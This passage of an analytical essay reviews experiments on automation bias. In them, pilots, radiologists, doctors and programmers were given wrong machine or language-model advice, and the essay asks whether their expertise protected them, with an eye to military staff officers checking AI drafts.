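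The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged with the aircraft between them. Any airline pilot knows that forecasts can be wrong, so pilots should have been able to catch this error. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion accepted it, while one of the ten who drew their own routes chose the eastern route.

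These pilots were not fully protected in the sense used earlier, because 90 per cent avoided the bad route without advice and only 60 per cent avoided it with wrong advice. But the groups were very small. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the same experiment and reports that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which is true but compares four pilots with one. If the version of the program made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30 per cent of the time. The first problem gives much firmer evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots choose, because the differences between the groups were far too large to put down to chance, although the route suggested in that problem was reasonable.

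### How the pilots came to accept a bad plan

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. At least three of the four who accepted the bad eastern route must therefore have looked at an alternative in detail.

The pilots talked aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow their reasoning. Several of them noted the computer's eastern route and then came up with a western one. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. Seeing no other option, they went back to the computer's route. They had judged the western route strictly and on turbulence alone, and they never asked what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of them said in the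 debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider the label "overreliance" too shallow to explain what the pilots did. Such behaviour also makes it harder to divide the catch rate into checking, noticing and overriding. These pilots did check the computer's plan by comparing it with a rival plan, but they focused on the rival, so their check could not have revealed the flaw in the computer's plan.

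The first problem shows how pilots can use or fail to use the same knowledge. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. The ten who sketched their routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft could either turn towards its destination or stay north for longer. At that scale they could see that the early turn passed close to the forecast storm. They wondered whether the storm might move, and six of them chose a route farther from it. Of the 20 pilots who had the route-finding tool, 18 looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country and judged it fine.

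The researchers had not predicted this. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that the first problem would show this effect. They admit that they had looked at the problem in much the same way as the pilots with the automatic version.

Smith and colleagues draw on an older study of people planning a day's errands, which found that planners work on the outline and the details at the same time, so a detail sometimes changes the outline. A person who receives a finished plan sees the outline first and may never examine the details. The major would think about the narrow bridge if she had to place each company on the road herself, but she may not if she only reads the finished plan.

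Planning by hand does not guarantee a good route either. The one sketching pilot who chose the bad eastern route picked each leg for local reasons and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. In his debriefing, he too said that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot in that group flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route needed.

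### When the suggestion arrives

The experiment seems to show that a suggestion does most damage when it arrives before the person has begun to think. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew this conclusion from the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. An early recommendation affects how people see the situation as well as how they compare the options, and a poor one can push them strongly towards a poor decision. The dispatchers are relevant because they plan from a desk, as staff officers do. According to *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, their experiment was identical to the one the pilots did.

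The conclusion is plausible, but the pilots' third problem is weak evidence for it. The number who chose the bad route barely differed between the groups, with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. The groups also differed in more than timing. The tool proposed the eastern route if a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, but a western one if he allowed a little of each. So every pilot in the automatic group received the bad advice, but a pilot who asked for help might not have.

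*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) supports helping people earlier and more gradually. It tested continuous support with 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting. With this kind of support, a system helps pilots throughout a decision instead of only presenting an answer at the end. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations, though the benefit could be disrupted. The pilots' comments favoured tools that help them gather information quickly over tools that recommend what to do. The findings don't show how often the pilots caught wrong advice.

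When Alaska Airlines tried out Flyways, an AI program that suggests better routes, its dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions over six months from mid-2020, according to the magazine Aerospace America. They may have rejected the rest because they could tell good suggestions from bad, because they distrusted the algorithm or because they lacked time. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were good.

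### Flying hours

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. This is the most direct evidence from the flight-planning work on whether years in a profession protect people from a machine's bad plan, and at first sight they don't.

The study provides weak evidence about whether experience protects pilots. Only eight of the 30 pilots chose the bad route, so a moderate advantage for the more experienced could easily have gone undetected. All of them were professional airline pilots, so the study could only test something like whether 12,000 hours protect a pilot better than 6,000, not whether an airline captain does better than a student.

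Flying hours, as a measure, are also closer to years of service than to domain expertise. A pilot who flies around a storm finds out what that route was like, but seldom what would have happened had he passed it on the other side. By Kahneman and Klein's account, this is poor feedback for learning to choose between routes.

The usual source for the claim that experts are as exposed as anyone else is a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the problem affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice doesn't fix it. In their account, complacency, a failure to monitor the automation closely enough, appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skill might not help much in that situation, because an expert who is looking at something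 else can't use what she knows to check the automation.

The effect appeared in both students and pilots, but it may not be equally large in both groups. The pilot experiments support the claim that experts are not immune. They provide almost no evidence on whether experts do better than novices, because Skitka's students played a simplified game while Mosier's pilots flew realistic scenarios, so their error rates can't be compared directly. To measure how much expertise protects, an experimenter would have to give experts and novices the same task and the same wrong advice.

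Simple practice may fail to cure complacency because the machine is right most of the time, so people learn that checking is a waste of time. Practice at finding planted errors might still help, since the review's conclusion is only about simple practice.

### From the cockpit to the staff office

Checking a written estimate is probably harder in some ways than checking the alerts in these experiments. Skitka's students could test a message with one look at a gauge on the same screen, and they knew the gauge was always right. They still obeyed most of the wrong messages. The major has dozens of claims to check across four pages, and no similarly reliable source to compare them with. For some claims, such as the one about the enemy and the far bank, she may have no evidence to check.

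Pilots often have to act on an alert within seconds while busy flying, whereas officers may have an hour to read an estimate, show it to colleagues and return to a paragraph that bothers them. The cockpit studies alone therefore can't establish whether officers would catch more or fewer errors than pilots do, and even the idea that they would make the same kinds of mistake is an inference.

The flight-planning experiment is a closer comparison, but its program differed from a language model in two important ways. It made one kind of mistake, always for the same reason, so a pilot who used it for a month could have learned to distrust it near storms. A language model's mistakes are harder to learn to expect because they turn up in so many places. The planning program also gave only a line on a map and a few figures, whereas a language model gives reasons, which may add to its influence. In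 *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, an experiment with a different route-planning aid, participants understood and trusted the aid most when it came with a simple written explanation, which they preferred to a flowchart or annotated tables. They judged correctly how far to trust the aid, yet their performance still fell, possibly because they had anchored on its wrong answer.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer might show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. The military equivalent would be to ask the model for several courses of action. But Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the options they are given and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

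A staff could also do its own thinking first, as the brigade in Louisiana did. If the major roughly estimates how long the reserve needs before she opens the draft, and gets ninety minutes, the fifty in the march table will look odd to her at once. This takes time, which the staff hoped to save. She could also make the mistakes that people make unaided, like the pilots who drew their own route into a headwind, so she would still have reason to read the model's proposal.

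## Experiments with radiologists

The pilot experiments show that professionals sometimes accept a machine's bad advice, but none of them gave experts and novices the same wrong advice on the same task. Radiology researchers have done this several times. Hospitals already use AI to help read scans, and the people who read them range from first-year trainees to specialists with decades of practice. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can usually establish what a scan really showed.

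### One experiment, two conclusions

People who think experience protects against wrong AI advice and people who think it doesn't can both cite *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for a patient. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had chosen, though the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

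The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes and the average time spent reading mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Mammography experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
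| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

*Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), a news item for the public, reported that the radiologists' level of experience didn't matter. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, cite the study as showing that even the most experienced readers had the bias. Dratsch himself was more exact in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), where he said that wrong suggestions hurt the experts too, but less than they hurt their junior colleagues.

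The news item is wrong, because experience gave the radiologists a lot of relative protection. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, so a hospital that relied on them to catch the AI's mistakes would miss most of those mistakes.

The very experienced radiologists rejected much more bad advice than the inexperienced ones but no more good advice, so they had not just become more suspicious of the machine. When the suggestion was right, they chose a different category about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. These are minimum figures, because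 a radiologist who rejected a wrong category and then chose another wrong one counts as having missed the error.

A d′ near zero means that the beginners could barely tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. On a ten-point scale, their median rating was nine for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill.

Most of the gain seems to come late. Going from five months of practice to thirteen raised accuracy under wrong advice by only five points. The groups also differ in months spent reading mammograms, a closer measure of domain expertise than an officer's years of service.

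### What the experiment could not measure

The radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation. The falls in the table therefore reflect both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice. When the suggestion was right, radiologists with five months of practice scored almost as well as those with eleven years, which they would be unlikely to do without help.

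The claim that experts lost less depends on how each group would have scored without advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 45 per cent alone and the very experienced 75 per cent. Wrong advice would then have lowered the beginners' score by about 25 points and the experts' by about 30. The experts would still have given more correct answers, but the wrong advice would have harmed them slightly more.

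The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify. Each radiologist saw right suggestions on 28 of the last 40 mammograms and wrong ones on the other 12. If those 12 were harder, part of the fall would have happened without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity because it compared each radiologist's performance under right and wrong advice. That comparison controls for differences between radiologists but not between mammograms. The review also warns that the figures don't apply directly to practice, partly because the study used no real AI.

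In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI and once without it as a baseline. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

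Three of the readers were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the AI, they were certain that there was no aneurysm at these harmless spots in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's false marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, and recommended slightly fewer MRI scans with it. Three board-certified general radiologists were certain in 18 of 30 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

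The trainees and the neuroradiologists started from the same figure, so on these spots the specialists did better only when someone suggested a wrong answer. This experiment comes closest of all the radiology experiments to showing full protection, but it included only three specialists, and 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI also raised the share of real aneurysms the trainees found from 69 to 100 per cent, so taking it away from them would have led them to miss more.

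Some of the radiologists described pressure not to override the AI. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding from the AI even when they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. A third said the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear that an AI has found something, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. These radiologists could notice an AI's error and still not overrule it, for reasons that have little to do with skill. An officer who overrules a model's estimate on the record might face similar pressure, though that is an inference.

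### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Many of the radiologists in Kim's study assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch every aneurysm, and they worried little about any it might have missed. A more recent experiment suggests they should have worried more.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had failed to detect 14 cancers in the set. The median share of these cancers that the readers spotted fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

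The full results appeared in the journal *Radiology* on July 14, 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They are difficult to reconcile with the idea that expertise fully protects people from wrong AI advice, because experienced professionals doing their own kind of work with a real product missed cancers that they had found without it. The study provides no evidence on whether more experienced readers are better protected than less experienced ones, since it doesn't compare them and ten people would be too few for a useful comparison.

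The missed cancers are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students when the flying game's aid stayed silent.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on 14 mammograms of healthy women, but the readers correctly cleared more of these women with the false marks in view (a median of 39 per cent) than they had unaided (21 per cent). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a journal editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser contrasts the experienced readers' good judgment of false marks with their poor results when the AI missed a cancer.

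Another explanation is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone for further tests. Between the two rounds, the share they recalled fell from 71 to 39 per cent for the cancers that the AI missed, and from 79 to 61 per cent for the healthy women. A general reluctance to recall would lower both figures. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second session. The larger fall for the cancers suggests that the AI's failure to mark them also did some harm. The AI's marks on the healthy women's mammograms may also have reassured the readers, because each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100 and some scores were low. On one normal mammogram, where the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

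The cameras give some indication of whether the readers checked less or noticed less. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that the readers searched less, but the rate fell by only about 6 per cent, while the readers' sensitivity fell by almost half. Many of them may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. If so, officers might still miss what the model had left out even if their commander made sure they read the original order.

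Taib's set deliberately included many errors, with the AI wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. When the AI is mostly right, experienced readers can do better with it than without it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists with between 4 and 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. RSNA reported that they detected cancer more accurately with the AI's help.

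### Specialists and other doctors

Researchers can measure expertise by a doctor's specialty as well as by months of practice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. An artillery officer reviewing a medical evacuation plan is in roughly the same position as the second group.

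Each doctor received eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and written advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. The doctors then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a small change, or gave a different one. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Experts wrote all of it, and the researchers checked with other radiologists that even the wrong advice was plausible. Many wrong findings in a fluent staff estimate would also seem plausible to other officers.

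| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 50% | 38% |

The catch rate follows from the first two rows, because everyone else caught one of the two errors. Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the gap for the other doctors was 38 points. Accuracy with right advice was therefore about 90 per cent for radiologists and about 75 per cent for the other doctors.

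The radiologists caught more of the bad advice than the other doctors did and rejected much less of the good advice, about 10 per cent compared with 25. Their d′ is about 1.3 and the other doctors' about 0.4. Specialist training clearly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. The gap between right and wrong advice is nearly equal in the two groups, so it does not show this improvement. As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the harm done by the wrong advice remains unknown.

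Gaube and colleagues told half the doctors that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they were told it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. An officer who says he distrusts chatbots may therefore accept as many of their errors as anyone else.

The label did not affect the other doctors' accuracy either. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow any advice that looks competent. If officers do the same, the major might also miss the same wrong march time in a captain's draft, and a fair test of a language model would compare its drafts with human ones.

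The radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall. But neither experience nor anything else the researchers measured significantly predicted who would fall for the wrong advice. The study was poorly suited to finding such a link. Two-thirds of the radiologists were under 35, and each saw only two cases with wrong advice, which gave a very rough measure of any one doctor's susceptibility.

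### Who gains from the machine

The experiments above focus on wrong advice, but hospitals often ask a broader question: whose work improves overall when they introduce AI? A systematic review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, found that less experienced doctors gained more in some earlier studies, while more experienced doctors gained more in others.

The largest study of the question found that experience made no detectable difference. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. For each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far the AI moved those probabilities towards or away from the best available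 answer.

The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would benefit from three facts about each radiologist: whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in the chest, or had used AI tools before. These correspond fairly well to an officer's years of service, domain expertise and a very crude form of AI literacy. None of the three predicted the AI's effect, alone or together, and neither did a radiologist's skill without the AI.

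The study's comparison of experienced and inexperienced radiologists combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the AI was usually close to right, so the result doesn't prove that expertise fails to protect people from wrong advice. A veteran who gains little from good predictions and loses little from bad ones could have the same average as a novice who gains and loses a lot. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study and Yu's could therefore have behaved in exactly the same way.

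Large errors by the AI did do harm. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, the radiologists improved by about 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, they got worse by about 17 points, though such errors were rare and the estimate is imprecise. Overestimating a probability did more damage than underestimating it by the same amount. Taib's readers, however, had more trouble with the cancers that the AI missed than with its false marks. The two studies therefore differ on which kind of error is worse, and their tasks are too different to settle the question. Yu's radiologists saw a probability for every finding, even when it was low, while Taib's saw no mark where the AI had detected nothing.

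Yu and colleagues also identified a statistical problem that affects much of this research. Suppose a radiologist happens to read a set of X-rays unusually badly. She will probably do better the next time with or without an AI, but a researcher who gave her the AI for the second reading would conclude that it had helped a weak reader. Likewise, the AI would appear to have worsened the performance of a radiologist who happened to do unusually well the first time. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong link between weak performance and benefit from the AI, but it was purely an artefact.

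The trap affects one of the field's more alarming results, that computer help may harm the best readers most. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms twice, once with and once without a program that marked suspicious areas. The original analysis had found no significant effect. Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out.

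The researchers scored the readers by how well they could tell cancers from normal mammograms unaided, and scored each cancer's difficulty by how many readers had missed it unaided. The program raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six strongest readers' rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points. Those six had spotted about 40 per cent of the difficult cancers unaided, so the prompts would have left them at about 26 per cent, slightly below the weaker readers' unaided rate.

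The program's uneven accuracy is a plausible reason for such an effect. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, where people most needed help. A missing mark could lead a strong reader to overlook a difficult cancer they would have found alone, but it made no difference to a weak reader who would have missed the cancer anyway.

But the evidence for this is thin. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they drew the line between strong and weaker readers after seeing the results. They also chose the six strongest readers by their performance on the same mammograms, so some of the decline could be regression to the mean. They argue against this because readers' overall scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they found, but the correlation only narrowly missed significance. When they separated the cancers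 the program had marked correctly from those it hadn't, they found no significant effect on the strongest readers in either group. Yu's larger study, which avoided this selection problem, found that radiologists who were better without AI generally stayed better with it. The warning about the best readers is worth testing on officers, but the evidence is too weak to act on.

### Do laboratory results overstate the problem?

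In most of these experiments, no patient's care depended on the answer. People may accept advice more readily when a mistake has no consequences for them, and some evidence supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse information. Nine of the evaluations found automation bias and four did not.

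Five of the studies that found it had used crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, on problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had used participants with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on a task that was not part of their work. The three studies in which experts did their own kind of task found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on realistic tasks. (These groups add up to ten studies with bias rather than nine, so the count is slightly off somewhere.)

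Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the crowd workers had little reason to examine the AI's advice carefully. If so, the important difference is effort rather than skill. Having a stake in the outcome raises P(check) in the catch rate, presumably as much for a junior officer as for a senior one. The survey can't separate effort from skill, because the experts doing their own work had both more knowledge and more reason to care. It also counts studies for and against without measuring the size of the bias in each, and it includes only seven studies of experts.

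The survey included none of the radiology experiments described above, and they don't fit its pattern well. The task Taib's readers did was nearly the same as their everyday work, yet they still missed many of the cancers they had found alone. Evidently, using experts and realistic tasks doesn't remove the problem, although it may reduce it.

The radiology experiments could overstate the problem in hospitals. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust in the AI before introducing the errors. Gaube's doctors spent perhaps 15 minutes on eight cases in return for a raffle entry. Taib's readers had little experience with AI and might have learned its weaknesses with time.

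Other features of the experiments could make expertise look more protective than it is in practice. People who know that researchers are watching tend to be careful. AI errors in practice are also usually much rarer than the 12 in 40 that Dratsch's radiologists saw. A radiologist who has seen an AI get hundreds of scans right in a row has less reason to check the next one, and Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a reliable system may fail to notice when an update makes it worse. It isn't clear which set of effects is larger, so there is no good reason to adjust the laboratory figures up or down before applying them to practice.

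Applying these findings to officers requires a further inference, because the two jobs differ. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look again at the scan, which contains most of what she needs to judge the suggestion. An officer who doubts an AI draft has to look outside it. The radiologists could check the AI with little effort, and many of their errors still went uncorrected. Reading a scan is also a perceptual skill built up over thousands of similar images, and few officers will ever have compared thousands of estimates with what happened afterwards.

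## Trials of professionals given wrong language-model advice

Since 2025, several research teams have measured how professionals respond when a language model gives them wrong advice. A language model writes its advice in sentences and gives reasons, whereas most of the radiologists in the experiments above saw a mark, a category or a percentage. Most of the participants in the newer studies were doctors. They judged a written case with written advice beside it, which is closer to the major's task than watching an alert or reading a scan.

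### Doctors with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

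Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final answers. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in.

Doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases in the flawed-advice group and 90.5 per cent in the other, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

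These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The doctors with flawed advice also had much more variable scores (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7). If scores had dropped uniformly on the three flawed cases, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 24. It seems that some doctors kept most of their points on those cases while others lost nearly all of them.

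The trial's abstract gives no results by years of practice, so it doesn't show whether senior doctors lost fewer points than junior ones. A trial of this size could hardly have answered that question reliably. The researchers planned to enroll enough doctors to detect a difference of 8 points between the two groups. Splitting each group into senior and junior halves doubles the uncertainty, so the senior and junior doctors' losses would have had to differ by about 16 points for the trial to detect it.

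The trial is more informative about AI literacy. Twenty hours of training is more than most officers are likely to get before they use a chatbot, and it did not keep these doctors safe from wrong advice. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Skitka's training cut the number of wrong messages that students obeyed by about a third, and the doctors' course may have helped as much and still left a large gap. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so, as with Dratsch's radiologists, we don't know how much harm the wrong advice itself did.

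### What a warning light added

The same team reported a second trial in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 doctors, again trained in AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without them (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

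A red light marks a recommendation as doubtful without indicating what the patient has, so a doctor who did better because of it had to find the better answer in her own knowledge or in a reference book. At least some of the doctors must therefore have been able to correct errors they would otherwise have accepted. Their knowledge alone had not given them a reason to question those particular recommendations.

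This result is encouraging for efforts to help doctors, but less so for relying on their expertise. Armed forces expect officers to tell good advice from bad themselves, and in this trial three other models did part of that work. The trial can't show whether the light cues made doctors think harder or just marked which recommendations to ignore. It also had no group with error-free advice, so nobody knows how much of the harm the cues undid.

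### Drafts that needed only approval

In both of these trials the doctors wrote their own answers and could ignore ChatGPT, but a staff officer often gets a finished draft and has to decide whether to send it on. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in almost exactly this position in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

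According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75 per cent) failed to deal adequately with each error. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one message containing an error, and that three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

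These figures also suggest that some doctors read a wrong draft closely enough to want to improve it but still missed the error. If seven to nine doctors sent a given wrong draft unedited, then another four to eight changed something in it and left the error in place. An officer who returns a draft with a dozen corrections may look like a careful checker, but corrections to tone and layout don't show that he has checked the march table.

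All the doctors were qualified in the subject and reply to patients as part of their ordinary work, so the low catch rate is hard to blame on a lack of domain expertise. The study included no novices, and nobody wrote replies without a draft, so it doesn't show how much worse novices would have done or how many errors the doctors would have made themselves.

### Senior and junior readers of the same advice

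*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison by seniority. Twenty residents (trainee radiologists) read written reports of breast scans rather than the scans themselves. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check the following year.

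Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. This removes a weakness of Dratsch's experiment, in which the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway.

| Residents | Correct, right estimate | Correct, wrong estimate | Median trust in right estimates (1–5) | Median trust in wrong estimates (1–5) |
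|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Years 4–5, after a rotation in breast imaging | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

Wrong estimates barely reduced the advanced residents' accuracy. Their d′, calculated from the table, is about 2.6, compared with 0.6 for the early-stage residents. On the cancers, wrong estimates cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, while the advanced residents scored 88 per cent with right estimates and 96 per cent with wrong ones. This trial comes closer to showing full protection than any other trial with text.

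However, the task made the errors unusually easy to catch. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by between 33 and 80 percentage points, and the report on the same page described findings that contradicted them. The major's task would be as easy if her draft gave the correct distance and road speed next to the impossible time. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which would make most people wary. The trial was small as well, with only ten residents in each group.

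In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions went with a large fall in accuracy even among very experienced radiologists, while the accuracy of these advanced residents, who were still in training, barely changed. Years of practice can't explain that difference, so the kind of error and the evidence shown with it must matter a great deal. All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the study can't show whether their resistance came from that rotation or from general seniority.

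The evidence from programmers is similar but weaker. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which people debugged programs, some with help from GPT-4o mini. The researchers could use mathematical proof to establish whether a repair was correct. Expert programmers could often suspect that something was wrong and ignore invented answers, while novices were at serious risk of failing. The programmers without the model did as well or better on most measures.

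*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports less reassuring results from 86 Python programmers, who judged machine-written assertions (statements about what a piece of code does). They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Their d′ works out at about 0.6, the same as the early-stage residents'.

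Slight doubt was apparently not enough to make people reject wrong advice. The early-stage residents trusted the wrong estimates a little less than the right ones, yet their accuracy still fell sharply. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, participants reported lower trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

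### What the doctors would have done alone

Most of these trials lack the baseline needed to test for full protection. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected one in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 doctors who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctor answered alone, saw a language-model system's answer with the passages it cited, and then chose a final answer.

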